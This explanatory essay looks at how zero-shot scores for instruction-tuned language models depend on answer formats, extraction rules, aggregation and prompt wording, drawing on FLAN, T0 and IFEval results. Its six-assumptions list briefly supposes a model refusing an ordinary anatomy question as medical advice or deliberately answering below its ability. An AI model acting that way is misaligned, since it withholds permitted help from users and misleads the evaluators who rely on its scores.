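# Testing Instruction-Tuned Language Models Without Examples: What Zero-Shot Scores Assume and What Answer Formats Distort

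## What happens in a zero-shot test, and what goes into the score?

A zero-shot test gives a language model an instruction and a question but no worked examples, or "shots." The model writes a reply, and a program compares it with a stored answer. The model's score is the share of correct replies over hundreds or thousands of questions. Researchers call the set of questions and its scoring rule a benchmark. A few-shot test also puts several worked examples in the prompt, before the question being scored.

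Whether a model needs the examples depends on its training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can only continue text, so a bare question is a poor prompt for it. A plausible continuation of a question may well be another question. Developers then train the base model to respond to requests as asked, which produces an instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant or a reasoning model.

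Researchers designed the early evaluation prompts for base models. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says these prompts usually included three to eight or more solved examples, such as five for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Early instruction-tuned models such as FLAN and T0 could take a question without examples, but evaluators were slow to drop them. Lambert's team still used a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot prompts to test its Tülu 3 model in the summer of 2024. By early 2025, according to Lambert, "everyone" was using zero-shot prompts for such models. OpenAI's test library *simple evals* describes few-shot prompts as left over from the evaluation of base models, and the independent evaluators Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*,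 both describe testing with instructions and no examples. Some older benchmarks still include examples. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that two still put solved examples before the question.

### From prompt to score

Consider an invented multiple-choice question, with an instruction about the form of the reply:

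```
Which organ filters waste from the blood and produces urine?
A. Liver
B. Kidney
C. Spleen
D. Pancreas
Reply with only the letter of the correct option.
```

One way to score the question, log-probability scoring, needs no written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.35, the other three letters 0.15 between them, and the remaining 0.50 to tokens such as "The" that would open a sentence. The program ignores the 0.50 outside the four letters, takes B as the answer, and marks the question correct.

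A variant drops the letters and scores the full text of each option. LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats*, a guide to a widely used test program, lays out one question about the capital of France both ways, once with lettered options and once with only the word "Answer:", after which the program measures how probable "Paris" is as a continuation. If the prompt occupies tokens 0 to *m* − 1 and option *i* occupies tokens *m* to *nᵢ* − 1, the score of the option is, in the notation of EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*,

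$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{j=m}^{n_i-1}\log P(x_j\mid x_{0:j})$$

Each additional token adds a zero or negative term to an option's log-probability, so longer options tend to score lower. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.25, while four have a joint probability of about 0.06. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the option's length. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, divides by the number of bytes in the option, but it scores only base models this way and requires instruction-tuned models to write out their answers.

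Log-probability scoring always returns an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked the model to forecast how many out of a hundred readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², because it was starting to answer the quoted question. The scoring program still compared the five numbers and returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way were no better than chance at separating readers who answered correctly from those who didn't.

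The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then extract the answer from it. *Global PIQA* does this for its instruction-tuned models, and so does *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, whose prompt allows any amount of reasoning as long as the final letter is inside an answer tag. *INCLUDE-2.0* avoids log-probabilities because several commercial models do not provide them, and because they are biased by how a model splits text into tokens and by the length of the options. It acknowledges that a written reply in a fixed format may mix regional knowledge with skill at following instructions, but defends the choice on the grounds that this skill is a minimal requirement for a modern model. That may be a reasonable requirement for a product, but the resulting score still does not measure regional knowledge alone.

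Scoring a written reply requires answer extraction, which means finding the model's answer in the text. Suppose three models correctly answer the kidney question with "B", "B. Kidney" and "The answer is the kidney". The strictest common rule is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is identical to the expected string. A more lenient program searches the reply for the first capital letter that stands alone and names an option. An even more lenient method uses a second language model to read the whole reply and report which option the first model chose.

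| Reply | Exact match with "B" | Search for a lone letter A–D | Extraction by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | correct | correct | correct |
| B. Kidney | wrong | correct | correct |
| The answer is the kidney | wrong | no answer found, usually counted wrong | correct |

A lenient letter search can also misread a reply. If a fourth model wrote "A kidney does this", the search would record option A. Using a second model does not guarantee a correct reading either, although its task is narrower than grading. In *QVAC Genesis III*, Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) instruct theirs not to solve the question or judge the answer, but to return only the option chosen or one of two codes: one for a reply with no clear answer and one for a reply with several conflicting answers.

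The same stored replies can therefore receive more than one score. LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* gives a configuration that applies two rules, "strict-match" and "flexible-match", to one set of replies. Exact match remains the most common choice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring and 40.0% included multiple-choice questions.

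### Five stages

Berriche and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain of operations, each of which works on the output of the one before. For a benchmark *b* and a model *m*, the score is

$$S_b(m)=A_b\bigl(E_b\bigl(I_b(m,\,P_b(D_b))\bigr)\bigr)$$

The formula reads from the inside out. *D* is the data: the kidney question, its four options and the stored answer B. If the stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark. *P* turns the data into a prompt, and covers the wording of the instruction, the layout of the options and any worked examples. *I* is inference, in which the model produces its reply under particular settings, such as how randomly it chooses each token and how long the reply can be. A five-token limit would cut off the reply "The correct answer to this question is B" before the letter. *E* is extraction and scoring, the step shown in the table above.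 *A* is aggregation, which combines the marks for individual questions into one number.

Even the last step, averaging the results, involves a choice. Suppose a benchmark has 100 anatomy questions and 900 law questions, and a model answers 90% of the anatomy questions and 50% of the law questions correctly. Its score is 54% when averaged over all questions and 70% when averaged over the two subjects.

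The model enters the formula only inside *I*, and no term stands for its ability. Whoever built the test chose everything else. A score can therefore change even if the model stays the same, and in the cybersecurity audit a single such choice could shift a score by more than 80 percentage points. Written descriptions often omit these choices. A statement that a model scored 70% on a named benchmark usually identifies *D*, and perhaps the averaging rule, but leaves out the rest.

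In the study of measurement, reliability is how far a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If two research groups give the same model the same questions, but one grades by exact match and reports 40% while the other uses a letter search and reports 75%, the score is unreliable. Validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues use the fuller term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing under study, whether that is anatomical knowledge or something as broad as reasoning.

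A test can be reliable without being valid. An exact-match program gives the same stored replies the same score every time, and a model that always writes "B. Kidney" instead of "B" will always score zero. That score is repeatable, but it does not measure the model's knowledge of anatomy. Berriche and colleagues, who studied only reliability, call it necessary but not sufficient for valid evaluation. Bean and colleagues, who address validity, list instruction-following among the secondary abilities that can distort a measurement unless they are measured separately. They recommend that designers test how format rules affect performance and check that their extraction programs are accurate.

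### Readable replies and correct replies

A little arithmetic shows how the form of replies enters a score. Let *N* be the number of questions, *V* the number of replies from which the program can read an answer, and *C* the number of those answers that are correct. Vitabile and colleagues report two figures for each model they test: *V*/*N*, which is the valid-reply rate, and *C*/*N*, the accuracy over all questions, with every unreadable reply counted as wrong. A reply has to be readable before the program can mark it correct, so

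$$\frac{C}{N}=\frac{V}{N}\times\frac{C}{V}$$

In words, accuracy over all questions equals the valid-reply rate times the accuracy among valid replies. The figures below are invented.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid replies | 950 | 700 |
| Correct replies | 665 | 595 |
| Valid-reply rate | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy among valid replies | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 66.5% | 59.5% |

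P leads by seven points on accuracy over all questions, but Q leads by fifteen among valid replies. The table does not show whether Q knows more and merely formats badly, because nobody knows what Q's 300 unreadable replies contained. If all of them had the right content, Q was right on 89.5% of the questions, and if none did, on 59.5%. The same reasoning puts P between 66.5% and 71.5%. The two ranges overlap, so only a reading of the lost replies could show which model answered more questions correctly.

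Accuracy among valid replies is a poor substitute for such a reading, because replies rarely become unreadable at random. A model that reasons at length may hit the length limit mostly on hard questions, so its valid replies would come mostly from easy ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how well models imitate human survey responses, addresses this by reporting two scores, one that excludes invalid replies and one that counts each as a failed prediction. When almost every reply is valid, the two scores are nearly the same, and the choice between them matters little.

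The valid-reply rate depends on the extraction program as well as the model. A letter search rejects "The answer is the kidney", but extraction by a second model accepts it. The letter search also counts "A kidney does this" as valid, because it misreads the word "A" as an option letter. Under log-probability scoring the rate is always 100%, because the program always finds a most probable option, so the identity can't reveal the problem in a case like the one Guo and colleagues describe.

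Models differ widely in how often they give replies that the scoring program can't match to an answer. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 documents into sixteen categories and counted any reply that the program couldn't match to a category name as an error. This happened on 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b and on 2,771, about 7% of the total, for Mistral 7B. When the researchers excluded every document on which at least one of their three prompts had produced an unmatched reply, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points on each prompt.

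## Why should a model trained on instructions need no worked examples?

A base model continues text, so an evaluator who wants an answer from it has to write something whose natural continuation is that answer. Worked examples are the usual way to do this. Here is an invented prompt for sorting film reviews:

```
Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Label: negative

Review: I would happily watch it again.
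Label: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Label:
```

The prompt contains no instruction. The two solved examples show that the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, not to summarize the review or guess the genre. They also show that there are two permitted answers, each a single lower-case word. Without them, "bad", "Negative." and "2/5 stars" would all be reasonable continuations, and an exact-match program would mark all of them wrong. In mathematics, as Lambert explains, examples whose solutions included intermediate steps also led models to reason before answering.

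Early base models often did badly without examples. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored much lower zero-shot than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suggest that prompts without examples look too little like the text GPT-3 was trained on. Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tested GPT-3 on one inference dataset with ten different prompt wordings. Its accuracy was 58.8% with OpenAI's own wording and a median of 53% with the other nine, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

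Examples may help more by showing the form of an answer than by supplying facts. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) cites earlier work by Min and colleagues, who found that in classification prompts, pairing each input with its correct answer was unimportant, while information about the permitted answers was crucial. If so, swapping the two labels in the film prompt would do little harm, but removing them would do a lot. This doesn't hold for every task. When Kung and Peng gave instruction-tuned models wrongly solved examples, scores fell, mostly on analogy problems, presumably because examples of those problems have to convey the relation between input and answer.

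### How instruction training works

Instruction training starts from pairs, each made up of an instruction and a good response. The instruction might be the kidney question from the previous section, including its rule to reply with only the letter, and the response would be "B". Developers put each pair into a fixed template, with one marker before the instruction, another before the response and a third at the end. They then adjust the base model's parameters, written θ, to make the responses more probable. For an instruction *x* and its response *y*, the loss, as Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) define it in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, is

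$$\ell(x,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and training minimizes its average over all the pairs. A response is a sequence of *T* tokens, so its loss breaks up into one term per token:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The instruction appears only to the right of the bar, so the model conditions on it, but the loss counts only the response tokens. These include the end marker, so the model also learns when to stop.

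The earlier kidney example shows what this loss can teach. There the model gave "B" a probability of 0.35 and the four letters together 0.50. Its loss on the token "B" is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. "B" holds 70% of the probability that lies on the letters, so

$$-\ln 0.35=-\ln 0.50-\ln 0.70\approx 0.69+0.36$$

The 0.69 comes from the chance that the model does not begin with a letter, and the 0.36 from the chance that it begins with the wrong one. Training could remove about two thirds of the loss by teaching the model to start with a letter, without improving its knowledge of anatomy, and the formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of progress.

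Most developers then add training on preferences. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on moving models into new languages, lists the three stages of the procedure as supervised training, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The supervised stage is the training described above. Next, people compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to score the preferred reply higher. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

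Later methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and work from the comparisons themselves. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two reward values into a probability of preference:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%.

Comparisons can teach a model something that pairs of instructions and good responses cannot, because a rater can reject a correct reply that ignores a one-word limit. But if raters like explanations, the model learns to explain, and may write a sentence where a test requires a letter. Reasoning models usually get another round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a program rewards a reply only if it finds the right answer in the expected place.

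Together these stages could replace each thing that examples used to supply:

| What worked examples supply to a base model | What takes their place in a zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|
| The identity of the task | A written request, which training has taught the model to answer and not to continue |
| The permitted answers | A list of options in the prompt |
| The format of the reply | A rule such as "reply with only the letter" |
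| A cue to work in steps | A request to reason first, or a habit of doing so from training |

Everything in the right-hand column depends on the model doing what the words ask.

### FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

The first evidence that a written instruction could be enough came from experiments with held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues took a base model of 137 billion parameters and sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. To test the trained model, FLAN, on natural language inference, they trained a version on every cluster except inference and paraphrase detection, which is a similar task. They had to train a separate model for each held-out cluster.

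Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 with examples. Wei and colleagues also checked whether the instructions mattered, since practice on dozens of tasks might have been enough without them. They trained one comparison model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and another on the same kind of pairs with only the dataset's name before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks.

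Instruction training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. FLAN also beat its own base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. An instruction adds little to these tasks because they already have the form of text to be continued.

Sanh and colleagues built T0 at about the same time, from a base model of 11 billion parameters. They held out four kinds of task at once and trained a single model on the rest, using prompts from 36 contributors who were encouraged to vary their style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about sixteen times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved, contrary to FLAN's finding about size. Sanh and colleagues suggest that a different kind of base model and more varied prompts may explain the difference. Their finding on redundant instructions is consistent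 with FLAN's. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when they removed the instruction.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the one zero-shot testing now relies on. T0's multiple-choice tests scored the options by log-probability, so the model could not give an answer in the wrong form. The T0 results are therefore evidence that instruction training helps a model pick the right option on an unfamiliar task, but not that the model will write that option in the form the prompt requires. The T0 team also replaced prompts that required the model to answer by number with ones that asked for the text itself.

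InstructGPT comes closer to providing the missing evidence. OpenAI trained it on requests that people had submitted to earlier versions of the model, rather than on datasets rewritten as instructions. It has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in this additional training. Ouyang and colleagues report that it followed explicit constraints in the instruction more reliably than GPT-3 did. A rule like "reply with only the letter" depends on this skill, but GPT-3 was poor at it, so a model that improves on GPT-3 may still be unreliable.

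### The case for zero-shot tests today

OpenAI's notes on *simple evals* contain the plainest statement of the current rationale. OpenAI describes few-shot prompts and role-play openings, such as "You are an expert software programmer", as leftovers from testing base models, and attributes both partly to older models that were worse at following instructions. It prefers to give a short instruction, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", and let the model write out its reasoning. It believes this better reflects how models perform in realistic use.

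The historical argument is right that a workaround for a weakness has no purpose once the weakness is gone, but it doesn't establish that the weakness is gone. The realism argument is stronger. Few people put five solved problems in front of a question to a chatbot, which is a reason to drop the examples. But few people tell it to answer with a single letter either, so realism doesn't justify the strict format rule that often replaces the examples. OpenAI's own library was also not entirely zero-shot, since it kept three examples for DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The company stopped adding new models to the library in July 2025.

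Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, give a more careful reason that also applies to base models. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs by one artist that received a certain nomination. They test instruction-tuned models zero-shot but give base models five worked examples. They argue that a base model that failed a zero-shot prompt might lack the facts or might not have understood the requested output format, and the score wouldn't show which. Worked examples are the minimum needed to get a list from a base model reliably. A tuned model has learned to follow formats in training, so it shouldn't need them.

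The results only partly fit that last step. The main score combines how many of a model's list items are correct with how many of the expected items it found. A separate score gives the share of replies with the right list structure, which is flat for simple questions and nested when the question also asks for details about each item.

| Model and condition | Factual score | Correct list format |
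|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, base, five examples | 4.9 | 55.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned, zero-shot | 8.3 | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned, zero-shot with reasoning | 11.4 | 87.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, base, five examples | 8.6 | 52.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, tuned, zero-shot | 13.4 | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, tuned, zero-shot with reasoning | 18.2 | 90.1% |

For the larger model, the base version with five examples followed the format as often as the instruction-tuned version. The base version mixed flat and nested items in 18.6% of its replies, against 3.5% for the tuned version, which more often wrote fewer than the required three items. Compliance rose to about 90% only when the models reasoned before answering. This format is harder than a single letter because the model has to work out from the question which kind of list is wanted. Still, the prompt stated the format, and without reasoning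 the tuned models missed it in roughly four or five replies out of ten.

The base and tuned models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compare differ in both training and prompt, so the design does not quite isolate the effect of the training stage, although they say it does. The tuned models might have scored even higher with five examples, in which case their zero-shot scores understate their ability. Testing the tuned models with examples would show whether this is so.

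### What does the training teach?

A high score on unfamiliar instructions does not prove that a model follows them. To find out what else it might be doing, Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter model on NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition. In some training runs, they cut each classification task's definition down to its list of permitted labels and removed the other tasks' definitions entirely. On new tasks, the models trained this way did almost as well as the model trained with full definitions.

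This result is less damaging than it looks, because the prompts in that experiment also contained two worked examples. A model could learn the task from them and ignore the definition, much as a reader of the film prompt doesn't need an instruction. The result therefore applies less to zero-shot prompts, which contain only the instruction.

Their comparison with guessing is harder to dismiss. Before instruction training, only 27% of the model's replies to classification tasks were permitted labels, and its exact-match score was 12.78%. After training on a single instance of each task, 97% of its replies were permitted labels and it scored 43%. But a program that picked a permitted label at random, without reading the question, scored 42.6%, so almost all of the thirty-point gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed. Training on 200 instances per task raised the score to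 52%, so further training did add something beyond the format, though the model still scored only about nine points above guessing.

The same confusion can also hide a model's ability, as Kung and Peng found when they compared their model with T0 on these tasks. They scored each model's free replies and then used constrained decoding, which lets a model write only a permitted label.

| | Replies with a permitted label | Exact match, free reply | Exact match, constrained |
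|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.65% | n/a |
| Kung and Peng's model, 10 instances per task | 96.23% | 44.29% | 47.12% |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03% | 51.31% |

T0 did worse than guessing when it replied freely, but it was the best of the three models under constrained decoding. T0's original evaluation could not have shown this gap because it did not score written replies.

These results undermine the inference that a higher zero-shot score means better understanding of instructions, at least where the questions have only a few labels and no one reports the score for guessing. The rise from 27% to 97% supports, if anything, the claim that training teaches format compliance. Kung and Peng studied no model above 7 billion parameters and none with preference training, and their later test suggests that the mix of training instructions matters. When they shortened the definitions at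 test time, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a wide range of requests, lost about ten points on tasks that required writing text (from 44.40 to 34.80) but only about three on classification, so it was evidently using the definitions for the writing tasks.

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions altogether. They took 1,030 pairs, replaced every instruction with an empty string, written ∅ here, and trained on the responses alone. The loss for each response became

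$$\ell(\varnothing,y)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid\varnothing)$$

Training only on responses can teach a model what good responses look like in general, but not which response belongs to which request. The resulting model still mostly answered what it was asked. In a blog post about the work, also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls having expected nonsense. The researchers had another language model compare its replies with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B trained only on responses won 43.3% of the comparisons, against 2.4% for the base model. Results for a second base model, OLMo, were nearly the same.

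One explanation is that base models can already match requests to responses. The base Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's true response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time. Instruction training did not improve this figure, which was 77.4% afterward. But the base model does not favor responses over other kinds of text. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it may give the recipe a higher probability than a poem, but give another request, such as one for a cake recipe, a higher probability than either. Training on responses makes responses more probable in general, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests makes the right one more probable than the others.

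Some less suitable training data also had an effect. A Llama-2-7B trained only on poems, with their titles as the instructions, won 22.9% of its comparisons, and one trained only on grade-school mathematics won 23.7%. One trained on chess games won only 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues then wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raise the probability of ending the reply, penalize words already used, and shift the probabilities of fifteen particular words. When they multiplied the rules' probabilities with those of the model without any of this training, the combination won 24.4%.

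This is mostly good news for zero-shot testing. If a base model already connects requests with suitable responses, worked examples were not teaching it the tasks, and a tuned model does not need them for that purpose. The Llama-2 result alone would be weaker evidence because the model's original training text may have included instruction data, which OLMo's developers did not intentionally include. But the comparisons reward relevant, well-written answers to open-ended requests. Training on responses alone provides no examples of an instruction changing the form of a reply, and these experiments do not show that a model trained this way would answer the kidney question with a bare "B". A pretrained model may need little further training to be generally helpful but still need to be taught to follow an exact format.

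A model may also ignore the task in the prompt and do the task it usually does with text of that kind. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people and models pairs of sentences that looked like natural language inference, with an instruction to do something else, such as judge whether the two had the same meaning. They chose the sentences so that the two tasks had opposite answers. People followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, two tuned models of 11 billion parameters, tended to do inference anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, but its behavior varied a lot with the wording, and it did inference every time on the same-meaning prompt.

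A model like that can earn a high zero-shot score on a standard inference test without using the instruction, because the instructed task is the one it does by default. When the instruction was an irrelevant remark, such as one about Middle English inflections, people in the study also fell back on inference. They scored 0.79 on the Middle English prompt, between the models' scores of 0.67 and 0.83. This weakens a popular argument against the models, since success despite a useless instruction does not show that a model reads differently from people. The models date from 2023 and earlier, and the next section covers how well newer models follow test prompts.

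### Do examples still help a tuned model?

Instruction training reduced FLAN's need for examples, but examples still helped. When Wei and colleagues added them to the prompts, scores rose in every cluster of tasks, most of all in translation, question answering without a source text, and turning structured data into prose. These tasks have a large range of possible outputs, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples clarified the output format for the model. With examples, scores also varied less between wordings of an instruction.

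*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in mathematics. It tested eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and their tuned versions. When the prompt asked for reasoning but gave no examples, most of the tuned versions did far worse than their base models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. With eight examples, the difference nearly disappeared.

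| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 90.82% | 58.15% | 95.37% | 91.51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 67.02% | 96.21% | 97.42% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86% | 67.63% | 97.88% | 95.83% |

The table compares base and tuned models that were tested rather differently. Taken at face value, it reverses the rationale for zero-shot testing, since the tuned models need examples and the base models don't. The score is pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts is correct. The base models' attempts branched at the first token, so each started differently. The tuned models' attempts were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which allows so little randomness that they would be nearly identical. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, twenty independent attempts will include a correct one 99.9% of the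 time, while twenty copies of a single attempt will succeed only 30% of the time. Lambert makes the general point that a higher temperature can lower the score for one attempt and raise it for a hundred.

The reply format also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into two fields of JSON, a strict notation for structured data, and a program repaired some of the malformed replies. The base models could write freely, and a small helper model then looked for the answer. Only the tuned models therefore had to follow the kind of format rule that makes zero-shot scores hard to interpret.

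The sampling can't explain everything, since it should have handicapped the tuned models with examples as well. Yet the tuned Llama3-70B rose from 58% to 92% when it was given eight examples. It did not learn grade-school arithmetic from those eight, so its zero-shot score left out a third of the problems it could solve. The JSON rule is an obvious possible cause, because examples demonstrate a format as well as a method, but only a run without that rule could show how much of the loss it caused. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that instruction training damages mathematical ability, though it does undermine the assumption that a tuned model will show its ability in any zero-shot set-up.

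Findings like these add to an old disagreement about whether tests with or without examples better measure competence. Those who favor examples argue that a test should give the model every chance to understand the task, as an exam does with a practice question. Wei and colleagues' higher few-shot scores fit that view. Those who oppose them argue that examples do more than explain the task, so a score may reflect what the model picked up from five solved problems, which ordinary users don't supply.

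A zero-shot prompt can also benefit from solved examples that it doesn't show. Sanh and colleagues follow earlier researchers in reserving the name "true zero-shot" for tests in which nobody used solved examples to choose the prompt. If an evaluator tries ten wordings on labelled questions and keeps the best, the answers influence the wording. FLAN's result of 20 wins out of 25 used the template that did best on such questions, while T0's figures are medians over all the prompts. A zero-shot score is the natural measure of how a product responds to a plain request, but a low score is weak evidence that a model *cannot* do something until someone has tried examples, or a looser format, and seen no improvement.

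### Six assumptions

An evaluator who treats a zero-shot score as a measure of an ability such as anatomical knowledge has to assume six things. The kidney question can illustrate each of them.

1. The model understands the request. It takes the text as a question to answer, and does the task that the instruction describes, not another that it associates with similar text.
2. It tries. It does not refuse the question as medical advice, for instance, or deliberately answer below its ability.
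3. It complies with the format, and replies "B" and not "The answer is the kidney".
4. The format does not change the answer. A model that would have reached "kidney" after two sentences of reasoning still reaches it when the rule allows only one letter.
5. The scoring program reads the reply correctly, and does not take the "A" in "A kidney does this" for an option.
6. The model would do the same if the evaluator reworded the instruction.

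Instruction training makes the first and third of these more plausible than they were for base models. It has less to do with the others, and the fifth isn't about the model at all. Nor does any one of them have to fail badly for a score to move. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers, understands 98% of the requests, tries on 99%, complies with the format on 95%, and has 98% of its replies read correctly. If these failures are independent and no guess is lucky, its score is

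$$0.90\times0.98\times0.99\times0.95\times0.98\approx0.81$$

and that is before the format has changed a single answer or anyone has reworded the prompt.

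## How reliably do models do what a test prompt asks?

A zero-shot prompt replaces worked examples with written rules, so a model's score depends on how often it follows them. Some benchmarks measure this directly, mostly with rules harder than those in an ordinary test prompt. Other evidence comes from tests designed to measure something else, in which a model could do the task but gave an answer the scoring program couldn't use.

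### Programs and judges

Most tests of instruction following add a constraint to an everyday request and check only whether the reply meets the constraint. IFEval, the best known, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints drawn from 25 types. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to get a good night's sleep. A short program counts the words, and the reply passes if there are enough.

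*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval and scored models on it in four ways. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model satisfies every constraint, and the instruction-level score is the share of all constraints satisfied. If ten prompts have two constraints each and a model breaks one constraint on each of three prompts, it scores 70% at prompt level and 85% at instruction level. Each score has a strict and a loose version. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with correctly formatted JSON. This reply fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

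These checks ignore the quality of the reply. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, point out that the main task does not affect an IFEval score, so a 400-word reply about sleep would pass even if it were nonsense. A knowledge test needs the right content and the right form in the same reply. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, tested both by adding simple instructions to multiple-choice questions, such as to print the correct option's text in capitals or in reverse. GPT-4o scored 81% when it gave the option's label, 4 points less when it gave the text, and 32 points less on average when it also had to manipulate the text. Part of that loss probably comes from the difficulty of spelling words backward, which has little to do with following instructions. But models also did worse when the added instruction should not have changed the answer, such as a rule about how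 to write numbers on a question whose answer was not a number.

Programs can't check some instructions, such as to use a friendly tone or to write for children. For these, benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the reply, and a second language model acts as a judge by answering them. This method covers more of what people ask for, but the judge makes mistakes.

### Scores in late 2026

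Frontier models now score near the maximum on IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured 95.9% for GPT-5. Some of this success comes from practice on the types of constraint IFEval uses. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types of constraint, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. The paper also acknowledges that IFBench's constraints can seem unnatural or contrived.

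IFBench scores are much lower. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 300 IFBench prompts with reasoning turned off. Strict prompt-level scores ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

How reliably models follow a constraint also depends on how much of the reply it covers. Goldstein and colleagues had models draft documents. In some tasks, certain constraints applied to only one section, such as a rule that the section be in German. Other tasks had no outline, and every constraint applied to the whole document. The scores below are weighted shares of the constraints that each model satisfied.

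| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

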